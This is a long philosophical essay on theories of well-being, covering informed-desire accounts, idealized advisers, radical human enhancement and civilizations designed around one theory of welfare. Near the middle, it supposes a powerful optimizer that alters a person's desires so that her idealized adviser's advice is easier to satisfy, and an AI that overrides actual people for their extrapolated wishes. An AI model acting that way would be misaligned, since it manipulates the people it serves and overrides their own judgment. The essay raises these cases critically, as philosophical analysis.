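People often choose without knowing what they are turning down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood and may now stay or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what those lives would be like, so he stays, although he might be better off outside. Parfit handles the case of the addict by counting only desires about one's life as a whole, but that doesn't help here, because the monk wants to be a monk for life.

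In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for whether a desire is rational. The person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at moments when they could affect the desire. The desire is rational only if it survives this process, which Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. For example, a man who avoids all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose the aversion once he has properly taken in how rarely dogs bite. The test uses only facts and logic, so nobody has to decide beforehand which desires are worthwhile.

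An informed person's wants can still be a poor guide for someone less informed. A woman who had mastered mathematics might want to spend the evening on a hard theorem, but her actual, untrained self would get nothing from it. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, therefore asks what an idealized version of a person would want to want if they were about to be in that person's actual situation. The idealized version, A+, is the actual person, A, with complete knowledge of A's body, mind, history and surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. For example, A+ wants no more information, already having all of it, but may well want A to seek some.

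In Railton's example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy drinking clear liquids, but would still want him to want them. Lonnie-Plus considers both Lonnie's present tastes and the ones he could acquire, so the advice suits Lonnie as he is.

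### Why informed wants might match the list

Many of the desires that separate desire theory from the objective list rest on mistakes, so a fully informed person would not have them. The remaining desires should be similar across people, because human beings have similar needs. Railton expects people with similar natures and circumstances to have similar interests, and observes that as people's beliefs become more alike, their desires tend to as well. Nearly everyone suffers when isolated, is curious about something and takes pride in a skill, so their fully informed advisers would mostly recommend friendship, understanding and achievement.

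Many philosophers accept what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the resonance constraint, which says that whatever makes people better off must be something they favor, or would favor if they were rational or informed. If they are right, it is doubtful that a good no informed person would care about belongs on any list. List theorists can reject the constraint, but they must then explain how something could be good for people who would never care about it, however much they knew.

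The informed-desire theory and the objective list theory still don't fully agree. Ira, the contented man who felt better off after letting his friendships lapse, might have an adviser who knew exactly what friendship would be like for him and still didn't recommend it. But if the list includes friendship as a good for everyone, it implies that he is missing something.

Informed desires could also match the list because of how philosophers designed the theory. David Enoch (2005), in *Why Idealize?*, argues that desire theorists have no good reason to correct people's desires. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and nobody would need to check. Similarly, if wanting something makes it good, it is unclear why anyone should correct the desire first. Enoch suspects that philosophers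 do so to get answers they already believe.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that a desire based on a false picture of something isn't a desire for that thing as it is, and that information corrects the picture. To find out which ice cream people like best, a researcher might have them clear their palates between flavors and vary the order of tasting, without any view about which flavor should win. Sobel adds that someone who wanted to rig the answers would be unlikely to choose a test whose results are so hard to know. This is a good reply to Enoch, but it also weakens the argument for convergence, which depends on our knowing roughly what informed people would want.

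### People who know everything and want something strange

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls would first look for another explanation for the counting, such as a neurotic aversion to company. But if there was none, and nothing could change him, Rawls accepted that a life centered on counting grass would be best for the man.

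In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a Harvard mathematician knows all her options and still wants above all to count blades of grass. This version doesn't mention pleasure, so a hedonist might reject the life too. Some people are sure that counting is best for her if she is informed and free of neurosis. Others are sure that it isn't, and neither side has many arguments left to offer the other.

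Railton's adviser would at least ask what else she could come to enjoy. If she could learn to love her colleagues' company, her adviser might well want that for her. The theories conflict only if she couldn't learn to love it, or if her adviser knew she could and still preferred the counting for her.

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a wider group she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. They make no factual mistakes, and their aims are consistent but bizarre. One is a Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer. Another, from Parfit, is a man who cares about pain on every future day except Tuesdays and would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid mild pain on Wednesday.

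It is hard to describe this man in a way that makes him coherent. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2009) reports Street's point that if the man's preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are in conflict. On Monday he is glad to have scheduled an agonizing operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he regrets it. If he doesn't mind the pain even on Tuesday, he is consistent, but it is doubtful that he is suffering at all.

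Street accepts that such people's reasons would depend on their own attitudes, however strange. Railton similarly concedes that some people may have natures that make unappealing things essential to their flourishing. We can call a cruel aim immoral without denying that achieving it would be good for the person who has it. List theorists who leave successful cruelty off the list would disagree that it is good for that person.

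If an ideally coherent eccentric is even possible, information and consistency alone can't lead everyone to want the things on the list. Human beings would want them only because of needs and tastes they already share. Nobody has met such an eccentric, so these cases may never affect advice to anyone alive.

### Comparing lives from the inside

The adviser has to know what each possible life would be like, but some experiences depend on not having had others. Someone who has kissed many people can't experience a kiss as a person who had never kissed anybody would. The monk's contentment may likewise depend on knowing no other life. If so, an adviser who has also been a cook and a gardener can't feel it as he does. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded from problems like these that the whole approach is "unworkable".

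*Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the writer Gwern on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes ways an adviser might learn about different lives. An adviser who only reads descriptions may miss how the lives feel. One who lives them one after another carries memories of earlier lives into later ones. An adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Each life would then keep its own character, but the adviser would have conflicting judgments from different lives and no neutral way to choose among them.

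Several philosophers deny that the adviser must be perfect. Anton Tupa argues that someone could assess a life correctly from facts about it, without taking the viewpoint of the person living it. Mark Murphy suggests that a theory requiring less than full information might escape the problem. Stephen Campbell proposes that the adviser compare lives in pairs and use points to settle ties and cycles, aiming for a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise.

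Points can't always settle the matter. Suppose that, after three different lives, an adviser ranks the monk's options in three different orders:

| Ranking made after | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life 1 | Monk | Cook | Gardener |
| Life 2 | Cook | Gardener | Monk |
| Life 3 | Gardener | Monk | Cook |

Two of the three rankings put the monk's life above the cook's, two put the cook's above the gardener's, and two put the gardener's above the monk's. If first place earns two points and second place earns one, each life scores three. A reader of Gwern's post did not find such results embarrassing. If equally informed versions of a person disagree about two lives, those lives may be incomparable.

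In 2009 Sobel still thought informed desires provided the most plausible account of well-being available, but left the problem of the first kisses unanswered. The replies are good enough for choices like the music teacher's hip operation, which need only a rough comparison. They help less with lives unlike any that people have lived, especially if living them would transform what a person cares about, because nobody could check the adviser's forecasts against experience.

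### Whether the advice is still yours

David Velleman (1988) objected in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that an adviser's wishes may also depend on how the facts are presented. Words, pictures and figures can all present the same facts accurately and vividly, yet each may lead to a different desire. A surgeon can tell a patient that nine in ten people survive an operation or that one in ten dies. Brandt's requirement that the facts be vivid doesn't determine which version to use.

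Letting the adviser take in every version helps only if the order makes no difference. Railton notes that we can often tell how one new belief would change a desire, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him. A long series of such changes might take us to A+, but only if their order doesn't matter, which Railton calls a big "if". Sobel's requirement that the forecast be accurate narrows the choice further, since it excludes presentations that leave a false impression. If two accurate presentations still lead to different desires, there may be no fact about what the informed person would want.

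Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asked whether the adviser would still be you. Someone able to appreciate every possible life from the inside would need a very different memory and temperament from yours, and it is unclear why that person's wishes should have authority over your life. Robert Noggle states the underlying requirement in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*: the standards for judging a life must not be completely alien to the person's own ends. Krister Bykvist goes further in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, arguing that how good a life is for you depends only on how you feel about it while you are living it. On that view, an adviser's preference between two lives doesn't make either one better for you.

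Railton's wording partly answers this worry, because the adviser has to imagine being in A's place. But Railton admits that the adviser might be psychologically unable to set aside everything else, and compares this to a measurement that disturbs what it measures. Sobel points out that we happily ask locals where to eat, and don't find their advice alien just because they know more than we do. But locals have much the same appetites as their visitors, while an adviser who has lived as a monk, a physicist and a Roman emperor may have much less in common with you.

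A recent objection concerns things that are good in themselves. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, unaware of a music festival near his apartment. Listening to music is good for David in itself, so his adviser wants him to go. Zhuang asks how we could tell that the adviser would want this, and finds every answer bad for Railton:

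- If only the adviser can know, the account seems circular.
- If we know because David already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind, and Railton wanted it to be independent of that.
- If we know because an informed David would love music, this gives no reason to the actual David, who may feel nothing when he hears it.

The first answer is less damaging than Zhuang suggests, since a fact can exist even if observers can't discover it. The third answer raises Rosati's worry again. Railton could reply that David's adviser, like Lonnie's, would consider how David would actually react, and wouldn't recommend a festival he could never enjoy.

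### Whether everyone's advisers would agree

Yudkowsky proposed a similar idealization for humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). A powerful AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed, and would require less agreement to rule out an action than to take it.

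Yudkowsky's system only partly resembles Railton's account, as another reader of Gwern's post pointed out. Railton defines what is good for a person by that person's informed wishes. Yudkowsky's system would instead ask informed people which values to follow, and they might tell it to maximize pleasure or to promote everything on a list of goods.

In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill doubt that reflection would lead people to the same values. Two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together whatever directions they take, so their closeness is little reason to expect them to be close after a hundred miles. If their directions differ by ten degrees, they will be less than two metres apart after ten metres but about 17 miles apart after a hundred miles. People have done very little moral reflection so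 far, so their present agreement may be like the walkers' closeness after ten metres.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people might still converge if the arguments for the correct view are much stronger than those for its rivals, or if having a good experience inclines anyone to believe that it is good. Without something like this, they see little reason to expect full agreement. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Others would also have to agree on which theory of well-being to accept and how to weigh one good against another. People could also reflect differently, for example in how they resolve conflicts among their desires and how far they move from their present views. If two people had an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each of ten such questions, they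 would agree on all ten only about 35% of the time.

The same disagreement can lead to a large or small loss, depending on how the goods trade off. Suppose two informed people care about pleasure and achievement, but one gives pleasure 60% of the weight and the other gives it 40%. On the straight frontier, where gaining a unit of pleasure means losing a unit of achievement, the first person would choose only pleasure. By the second person's weights, that outcome is worth two-thirds of the best one available. On the round frontier, the first person's choice would be worth 92% of the second person's best.

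Shared human nature may therefore lead informed people to want the same goods, but not in the same amounts. For this reason, Forethought finds it less plausible than many do that humans would agree with one another while aliens and AI systems would not. If only a very narrow range of futures is best, human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to it.

People might also ignore their advisers. You may suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would stop spending money on a birthday present for your partner, because you could no longer justify putting your partner's interests first. You would probably buy the present anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most people would reject such reflection as senseless, expect it to change nothing, or see their ideal self as an undesirable alien. They place more hope in partial agreement combined with trade between people who hold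 different values. An AI system could follow the advisers regardless, but it would then override actual people for the sake of wishes they don't recognize as their own.

### Same verdict, different reasons

If every informed person wanted friendship, desire theorists and list theorists would agree that friendship is good for everyone, but they would still disagree about whether it is good because people want it. Aristotle's remark that desire follows opinion favors the list theorists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of which things are good for people from the question of what makes them good.

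Railton's theory is hard to place on the second question. Facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear liquids good for him, and the adviser's wishes only reflect those facts. Railton compares the adviser to a perfectly informed physicist, who might give a radioactive decay event a probability of one in five. The laws of physics make that figure correct, whatever the physicist thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if something can benefit people who don't actually want it, the theory is an objective-list theory that uses informed desires to discover what is on the list.

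An optimizer needs two theories to rank every outcome it can reach in the same order. They then lead to the same choice, even if their reasons differ. Agreement about reasons isn't enough, since two desire theorists who idealize the monk differently could give him opposite advice. But a theory's account of what makes things good still helps to predict which outcomes two theories will rank differently.

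Desire theory is most likely to diverge from its rivals when an optimizer changes the person. Suppose it could alter the music teacher so that, even fully informed, she would want only to count blades of grass. Her present adviser would want her to keep her music and her friends. But Railton ties what is good for someone at a given time to the facts about that person at that time, so after the change a new adviser would recommend counting grass. If the optimizer's target were the share of such advice that people manage to follow, changing her might raise her score from 80% to 100%, while a list theorist would think she had lost nearly everything good for her. Rawls accepted grass-counting only for a man whom nothing could change, but an optimizer this powerful could just as easily have taught him to enjoy company.

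Letting only a person's present adviser decide would protect the teacher, because her adviser would reject the change. But it would not protect minds created from nothing, because they have no present adviser and their designer could give them whatever nature is easiest to satisfy.

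## Whether radically enhanced people would be better off

If technology extended a person's lifespan, intellect and emotional range far beyond human limits, a hedonist could call her better off as long as she enjoyed it and was still the same person. A desire theorist would have to choose whether to judge by what she used to want or what she wants now. An objective list theorist would have to decide whether more of goods such as knowledge and friendship would always make her life better. Each small enhancement might look like an improvement when she chose it, but the final result might look like a loss to the person she was at the start.

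### The case for becoming posthuman

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any human can now reach without new technology. The capacities he considers are staying healthy and active, thinking (which includes appreciating music and humor), and enjoying life and responding to it with fitting emotions. Leaving aside cost, risk and social effects, he argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive.

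Suppose the music teacher goes through the changes Bostrom describes. At first her minor ailments disappear, she remembers names easily, and she hears structure in music she used to miss. At 170 she is stronger than ever, has invented new art forms, and listens to music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak. She and her friends share thoughts that no unenhanced human could have.

Bostrom relies mainly on the judgment of people who already have a lot of some capacity. Gifted musicians seem at least as eager to improve as less gifted ones. Very old people usually want to go on living, even in poor health. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any of their remaining life for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. If more capacity is worth having all the way to the top of the human range, Bostrom thinks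 it would be odd if gains beyond that range had no value.

Even if gifted people value their abilities more than others do, the value of an ability could level off or fall beyond the human range, and a trend among humans is weak evidence about minds that work differently. Bostrom also concedes that some people may have become gifted because they cared more to begin with. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than be paraplegic, but most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. Bostrom takes this as a reason to trust those with experience. It also suggests that people come to value very different lives once they are living them, so an enhanced person might approve of her life whether or not it was better than her old one.

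Bostrom also argues that far more kinds of life are open to posthumans than to humans, so it would be surprising if humans already had access to all the best ones. He compares us to a tribe that has never left its valley. As with designed minds, the new options needn't remove the old ones, but the larger range also contains more lives that are terrible, and probably more that are superb by one standard and poor by another.

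### One person, three theories

A hedonist would count all the teacher's added pleasure as a gain in well-being. Bostrom suspects that humans can't sustain extreme pleasure without mania or some other imbalance. But he suspects that a differently built mind might feel constant bliss and still respond sensibly to the world, with differences in pleasure guiding it as pleasure and pain guide us. Someone who wanted only to raise the teacher's pleasure could leave her intellect as it was.

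A longer life adds pleasure only if an enhanced person doesn't tire of it. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an immortal life would eventually become unbearably boring. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, cites Richard Momeyer's reply that the world is too varied to exhaust, and that some desires, such as those for food and sex, return however often people satisfy them.

Desire theory gives a less clear answer because enhancement changes what the teacher wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Richard Pettigrew's proposal to take a weighted average of a person's preferences at different times. Suppose that by her present preferences her ordinary life scores 8 and the enhanced life 4, because she would drift away from her quartet and her old friends. By her later preferences, the ordinary life scores 3 and the enhanced life 9. Under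 this proposal, she should stay as she is if her present preferences get more than 60% of the weight. But if a point on the later scale is worth two on the present one, the threshold rises to 75%. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can make such comparisons between earlier and later selves.

Rachael Briggs suggests giving priority to the preferences a person actually has at some point in life, without favoring the present ones. Whichever choice the teacher makes might look right afterward. If she stays as she is, she never acquires the preferences that favor enhancement. If she is enhanced, centuries of new preferences may outweigh fifty years of old ones.

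For a list theorist, the answer depends on which goods can keep growing. There is plenty left to know, so knowledge could probably increase for a very long time. It is less clear that a vastly better memory would improve a friendship. In Bostrom's account, the early steps of enhancement replace weekends in the pub with old friends by time with new friends who discuss weightier things than football. He says the person's life improves at this stage by any reasonable criteria, but a list theorist who values long friendships would count the lost time with old friends as a loss.

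The teacher's life could also contain less achievement if everything she used to find difficult became easy. Bostrom answers that she could take on harder challenges, and that people who learn to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs.

### When nothing needs doing

Harder challenges are a less convincing answer if machines can meet all of them better than people can. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well. He calls the result "post-instrumentality", a condition in which nobody's efforts are needed for practical purposes. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts this with the "shallow" utopias of earlier writers, where sickness and scarcity remain but society handles them better. Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, calls the threat this poses "existentialist" rather than existential, because it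 concerns meaning and not survival. Even self-improvement might lose its practical point, since the teacher would not need to practice the cello if a machine could give her the skill overnight.

Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* lists several sources of meaning that Bostrom considers. People could make the universe more interesting, honor their elders' traditions, orient themselves toward the good, or seek enchantment. A friend could also give them a "gift of purpose" by needing them personally to do something. For example, if an old friend wants the teacher herself to play at his birthday, no machine can replace her, however well it plays.

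The gift of purpose would satisfy a desire theorist, since both friends get what they want, and a list theorist could count it as part of their friendship. It is more doubtful that the gift leads to much of an achievement if the friend who receives it could have acquired the skill overnight. Hedonists don't need this solution, because pleasure doesn't require being useful, and a person who could adjust her own moods need not mind being useless.

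Arena Magazine objects that Bostrom pictures people with much the same biology and desires as today, even though anyone who lived to see such a world would change. The purpose a person gets from a friend's request might survive that change, because it depends on whom the friend asks, not on what that person can do. Purpose drawn from tradition is less likely to survive, since an enhanced person might no longer care about her elders' way of life.

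### Agar's defense of human limits

Nicholas Agar defends human limits in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). He accepts moderate enhancement, up to or slightly beyond the best humans can now do, but rejects radical enhancement. The examples Blackford quotes are an intellect far beyond Einstein's, athletic ability far beyond Usain Bolt's, and a life far longer than Jeanne Calment's 122 years. Agar thinks people should judge enhancements by human values, not by how much they increase a capacity.

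People value an activity both for its results, such as the prize money from a chess tournament, and for what it involves, such as planning a strategy. Agar thinks we can get the results without radical enhancement, and that superhuman versions of an activity lack much of what we value in the activity itself. *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014), a post by the philosopher John Danaher on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, explains the argument. We engage "veridically" with an activity if we can imagine fairly accurately what doing it is like. Ordinary players can follow Garry Kasparov's notes on a game because he once played at their level. Nobody can think like Deep Blue, the computer that beat him in 1997 by examining 200 million positions a second, and people still prefer to watch humans play.

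Danaher objects that Agar's argument describes what interests us rather than what would be good for us. He also finds some superhuman feats easy to imagine, including Agar's example of a runner who could sprint for fifteen minutes or more with tiny robots carrying oxygen in the blood. Anyone who has sprinted and has also run for a long time can roughly imagine combining the two. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Agar allows that enhanced people might discover goods that thrill them, as adults discover goods that children can't appreciate. His argument is therefore better at explaining why posthuman goods don't attract us now than at showing that they would be worthless to us later.

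Agar's stronger argument is about goods that people already have. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), he writes that we care about Jane Austen's novels for their insight into human beings, and about our families for the distinctively human ways we relate to them. An enhanced judge might consider these attachments worthless, but people who don't expect to become such judges can reject that judge's authority.

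Blackford doubts that humans share enough values to support this view, and points out that some of us want to escape our limits. Agar grants that people want longer lives and greater abilities, but worries that enhancement would promote some human values at the expense of others. This worry needs evidence that the values compete. If the teacher could become far more intelligent and still love Austen and her son, she would not face that trade-off.

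### Choosing a life nobody can picture

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) opens with the choice of whether to become a vampire. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it and it also changes their core preferences. Paul's main example is becoming a parent.

Standard decision theory requires a value for each possible outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bet with an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100, which is worth 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100 = $2.50. The teacher can't do this calculation for enhancement because much of its value to her depends on what enhanced life is like, which she can't know in advance. Even if she could learn this, she would still have to choose whether to value enhancement by her present preferences or by the ones she would acquire.

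Some philosophers think people can know enough to choose. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that nobody can describe, and it seems rational to look. Ruth Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, also denies that the kind of choice Paul describes raises any difficulty for standard theories. Paul replies that people who look in the box because others liked it aren't choosing based on what the experience will be like for them, and that an authentic choice requires them to assign the experience a value themselves.

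People deciding whether to have children can draw on reports from many parents, but no radically enhanced person exists to ask. Blackford compares enhancement to a risky adventure without role models or manuals, and contrasts it with training to be a doctor. The first volunteers' reports would help later candidates only if those candidates resembled them in the ways that matter. Sarah Moss illustrates the problem with childbirth. Suppose half of all mothers call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't assume that her own chance of finding childbirth miraculous is a half.

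Paul's first difficulty concerns what the teacher can know. A hedonist could still say that the enhanced life would be better for her because it would contain far more pleasure, whether or not she can imagine it. The second difficulty is more serious for desire theorists, because even perfect knowledge of both sets of preferences wouldn't settle which set should count.

### Whether she would still be the same person

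Enhancement makes the teacher better off only if the enhanced person is still the teacher. Bostrom imagines an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, who agrees that the composer Haydn had the better life. Turning into Haydn might still do Bloggs no good, because he would lose his memories, goals and personality and might cease to exist. Bostrom thinks enhancement can avoid this. The case that the person survives is strongest if the changes are gradual and freely chosen, add capacities without removing old ones, and leave most of the person's memories, basic desires and relationships in place. Growing up changes children profoundly and removes some abilities, such as learning a language without an accent, but we don't think it is bad for them.

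Agar worries that the enhanced person would lose interest in her past. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher explains that the brain partly reconstructs memories, using present knowledge and interests to fill in an incomplete record. Ronald Reagan reportedly forgot in his last years that he had been president. Agar speculates that Reagan still had the memories but had lost the background knowledge he needed to rebuild them. An enhanced teacher could have perfect recordings of her old life and no desire to revisit them. Her return to the quartet after the hip operation might come to matter as little to her as learning to tie her shoes.

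Agar rejects the comparison between radical enhancement and growing up, because most children want to become adults and so have reason to respect the judgment of the adults they will become. He also points out that gradual change can be as unwelcome as sudden change, as in dementia. But dementia is bad because it destroys abilities, so it doesn't show that gaining abilities slowly would also be bad.

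Survival may also be a matter of degree. Suppose enhancement takes fifty steps, and each preserves 95% of the remaining memories, plans and attachments that link the teacher to her original self. About 8% would be left. If she should care about her future self in proportion to what is left, an enhanced life ten times as good as her present one would be worth 0.8 times as much to her. But the same rule might imply that a small child should not grow up, which is a reason to doubt it.

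Some people would regard a change of values as a kind of death. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and tells his wife to think of him as gone if he loses his ideals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Chan's distinction between metaphysical and practical identity. The teacher might remain the same person metaphysically but not practically, because her goals and preferences would be too different for her present self-interest to extend to her later life. A hedonist who cares only about metaphysical identity could still call her better off. If both kinds of identity are lost, the enhanced life may be better than the old one, but it isn't better *for her*, because the change would be more like ending one life and starting another.

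### Perfecting human nature or perfecting capacities

Perfectionists believe that a life goes well to the extent that someone develops and exercises certain capacities. Some tie these capacities to human nature. In an analogy that Bostrom discusses, a clover does well by thriving as a clover and would gain nothing by growing into a rhododendron. Other perfectionists value capacities such as reasoning in any kind of being that has them.

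Bostrom replies that people differ from plants because their interests depend partly on what they care about. He also argues that the appeal to human nature can support enhancement. In its best-known version, which goes back to Aristotle, humans are rational animals who flourish by developing their reason, and a posthuman could reason better. To oppose enhancement, a perfectionist would have to value something more specifically human, such as understanding that takes years of effort, or conversation with people about as clever as oneself.

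Agar avoids claims about the human essence. He says in his letter that there is nothing objectively inferior about being a posthuman or a chimpanzee, but that his own values would make it wrong for him to become either. He accepts that children born posthuman would not face the conflict between old and new values.

For perfectionists who value capacities for their own sake, the problem is that if more capacity is always better, no life is ever good enough, and all human lives may look poor beside what is possible. Blackford discusses a related but more extreme view from Ted Chu's *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014). Chu values happiness only for a larger cosmic purpose and urges humanity to create vastly more capable beings. Blackford asks why anyone should adopt such a goal if it serves none of the values they already have.

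Vaccari (2019) argues in *Why Should We Become Posthuman* that the case for becoming posthuman needs a universal basis for valuing things, and that attempts to supply one fail. Pleasure and understanding seem plausible candidates because both humans and posthumans could value them, but the two groups might weigh them very differently.

### Adding up small steps

Suppose the teacher becomes posthuman in three steps. She always values each unit of her old goods (her friends, her son and her quartet) at 1. There are also new goods that only an enhanced mind can have. She values each unit of these at 0.5 at first, and more as she changes.

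| Stage | Old goods | New goods | Value of each new good to her | Her life by her current standards | Next stage by her current standards | Her life by her original standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 20 | 22 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 11 | 3 | 33 | – | 5.5 |

Each step improves her life both by the standards she has when she chooses it and by those she has afterward, so she never regrets one. Yet by her original standards, her final life is worth little more than half as much as the one she started with.

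By her original standards, it is best to stop at stage 1, which resembles the moderate enhancement Agar accepts. But once there, she will want to go on. If she foresees this and can't commit herself to stopping, her real choice is between staying at 10 and ending up at 5.5, so she should refuse even the first step. Danaher's essay for IEET compares Agar's argument to the decision to start smoking, in which people have to treat their future selves as opponents who will want something different.

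The argument from small steps works if the standard stays fixed. For a hedonist, if every step adds to the total pleasure in her life, the last stage must have more than the first. The argument also works in this example if she keeps all her old goods, as in the case where Bostrom thinks survival is most secure. Her final life would then be worth 10 + 0.5 × 11 = 15.5 by her original standards. Whether she is better off therefore depends mainly on whether enhancement displaces her old goods, and going slowly doesn't prevent that.

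In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) proposes spreading enhancement over generations. Each generation would receive only moderate enhancements, some of them before birth or in infancy, and could decide to stop. No one's values would change radically, though the first generation's distant descendants would be posthuman from our point of view. Because no single person would go from human to posthuman, the plan can't show that the whole change would make anyone better off. Brennan admits that there is no sharp line between moderate and radical enhancement, but thinks some cases are clearly radical, such as living for a thousand years.

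Blackford also favors moderate steps, with a review after each. The teacher would approve every step if she judged it by the standards she held at the time, so the reviews would protect her original values only if she consulted those too. Giving her original values a permanent veto would go too far, because people often have good reasons to change their minds. But if she never consulted them, an optimizer could get her permission for every step and still lead her to a life she would have refused at the start.

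## A future civilization built on one theory of well-being

A technologically mature civilization could design minds to fit its theory of well-being. If the theory were wrong, the civilization might miss nearly everything of value, even if none of its members had any complaint. How much it missed would depend on both what welfare is and how it adds up. A recent proposal to value variety would rule out a universe of identical blissful minds, but it doesn't settle which minds are well off.

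### Three civilizations

Minds that engineers create from nothing have no old friends or standards to lose, as the enhanced music teacher did, so their creators have to rely on a theory of what would be good for them. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill include a mistaken view of well-being among the mistakes that could ruin a rich and peaceful future in which people mostly get what they want. They imagine a future full of "happiness machines", minds in bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth, and suggest that a list theorist might think it had lost almost everything of value. A hedonist might see a future of striving, understanding and friendship as a tremendous waste, because the same resources could have run happiness machines.

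Suppose that three civilizations have equal resources and each acts on one theory:

- The bliss civilization runs minds that feel intense pleasure for as long as they exist and do nothing else.
- The pebble civilization builds minds with wants that are easy to satisfy. One wants a certain pebble to stay where it is, and another wants there to be more than a thousand stars. They feel almost nothing.
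- The striving civilization consists of people who spend centuries on hard problems, raise children and make art. They often fail, but their knowledge and friendships are real.

| Civilization | Hedonist's view | Desire theorist's view | List theorist's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bliss | Best | Good if the minds want only bliss | Pleasure, but no other goods |
| Pebble | Nearly worthless | Best | Nearly worthless |
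| Striving | Pleasant but wasteful | Good, though many wants go unmet | Best |

Desire theorists can resist the pebble civilization by restricting which desires count, but engineers could get around the restrictions. If only desires about one's own life counted, desires about pebbles would be excluded, but the engineers could instead make each mind want to stay exactly as it is. Counting only informed desires wouldn't help either, since a mind could know everything about pebbles and still care about nothing else, like the mathematician who counts blades of grass.

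List theorists may have to give up the preference for the striving civilization shown in the table if the same energy could support many more happiness machines. Suppose one striving life takes as much energy as 1,000 machines. The striving life scores 8 for pleasure and 9 for other goods, while each machine scores 10 and 0. For a hedonist who adds up pleasure, the striving life yields 8 and the machines yield 10,000 for the same energy, so the striving civilization achieves less than a thousandth of what was possible. A list theorist who averages the two scores gives the striving life 8.5 and each machine 5, which makes the thousand machines worth 5,000. If welfare adds up across lives, this list theorist should choose the machines too. To reject them, list theorists must hold that pleasure alone is worth almost nothing, as on Parfit's hybrid view, or that many lesser lives can't add up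 to more than a great one.

A civilization can't confirm its theory of well-being by checking it against ordinary lives, because every serious theory fits those. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to very different curves passing through the same few points. Asking the inhabitants might not help either. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that future people could engineer themselves and their children to be highly satisfied with circumstances that are tragically mediocre compared with what was possible.

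### Value as a product of factors

If the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, a single mistake can eliminate most of that value. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of six factors that score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021 because of the one low score.

In their simple model, the factors are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the expected value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat as the best feasible future, scores 0.48. They call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best feasible one. Only about 1.5% of futures reach that threshold of 0.24.

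Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Assumption about the five factors | Expected value | 99.9th percentile | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and multiplied | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Always equal to one another and multiplied | 0.17 | 0.995 | 13% |
| Independent and averaged | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% |

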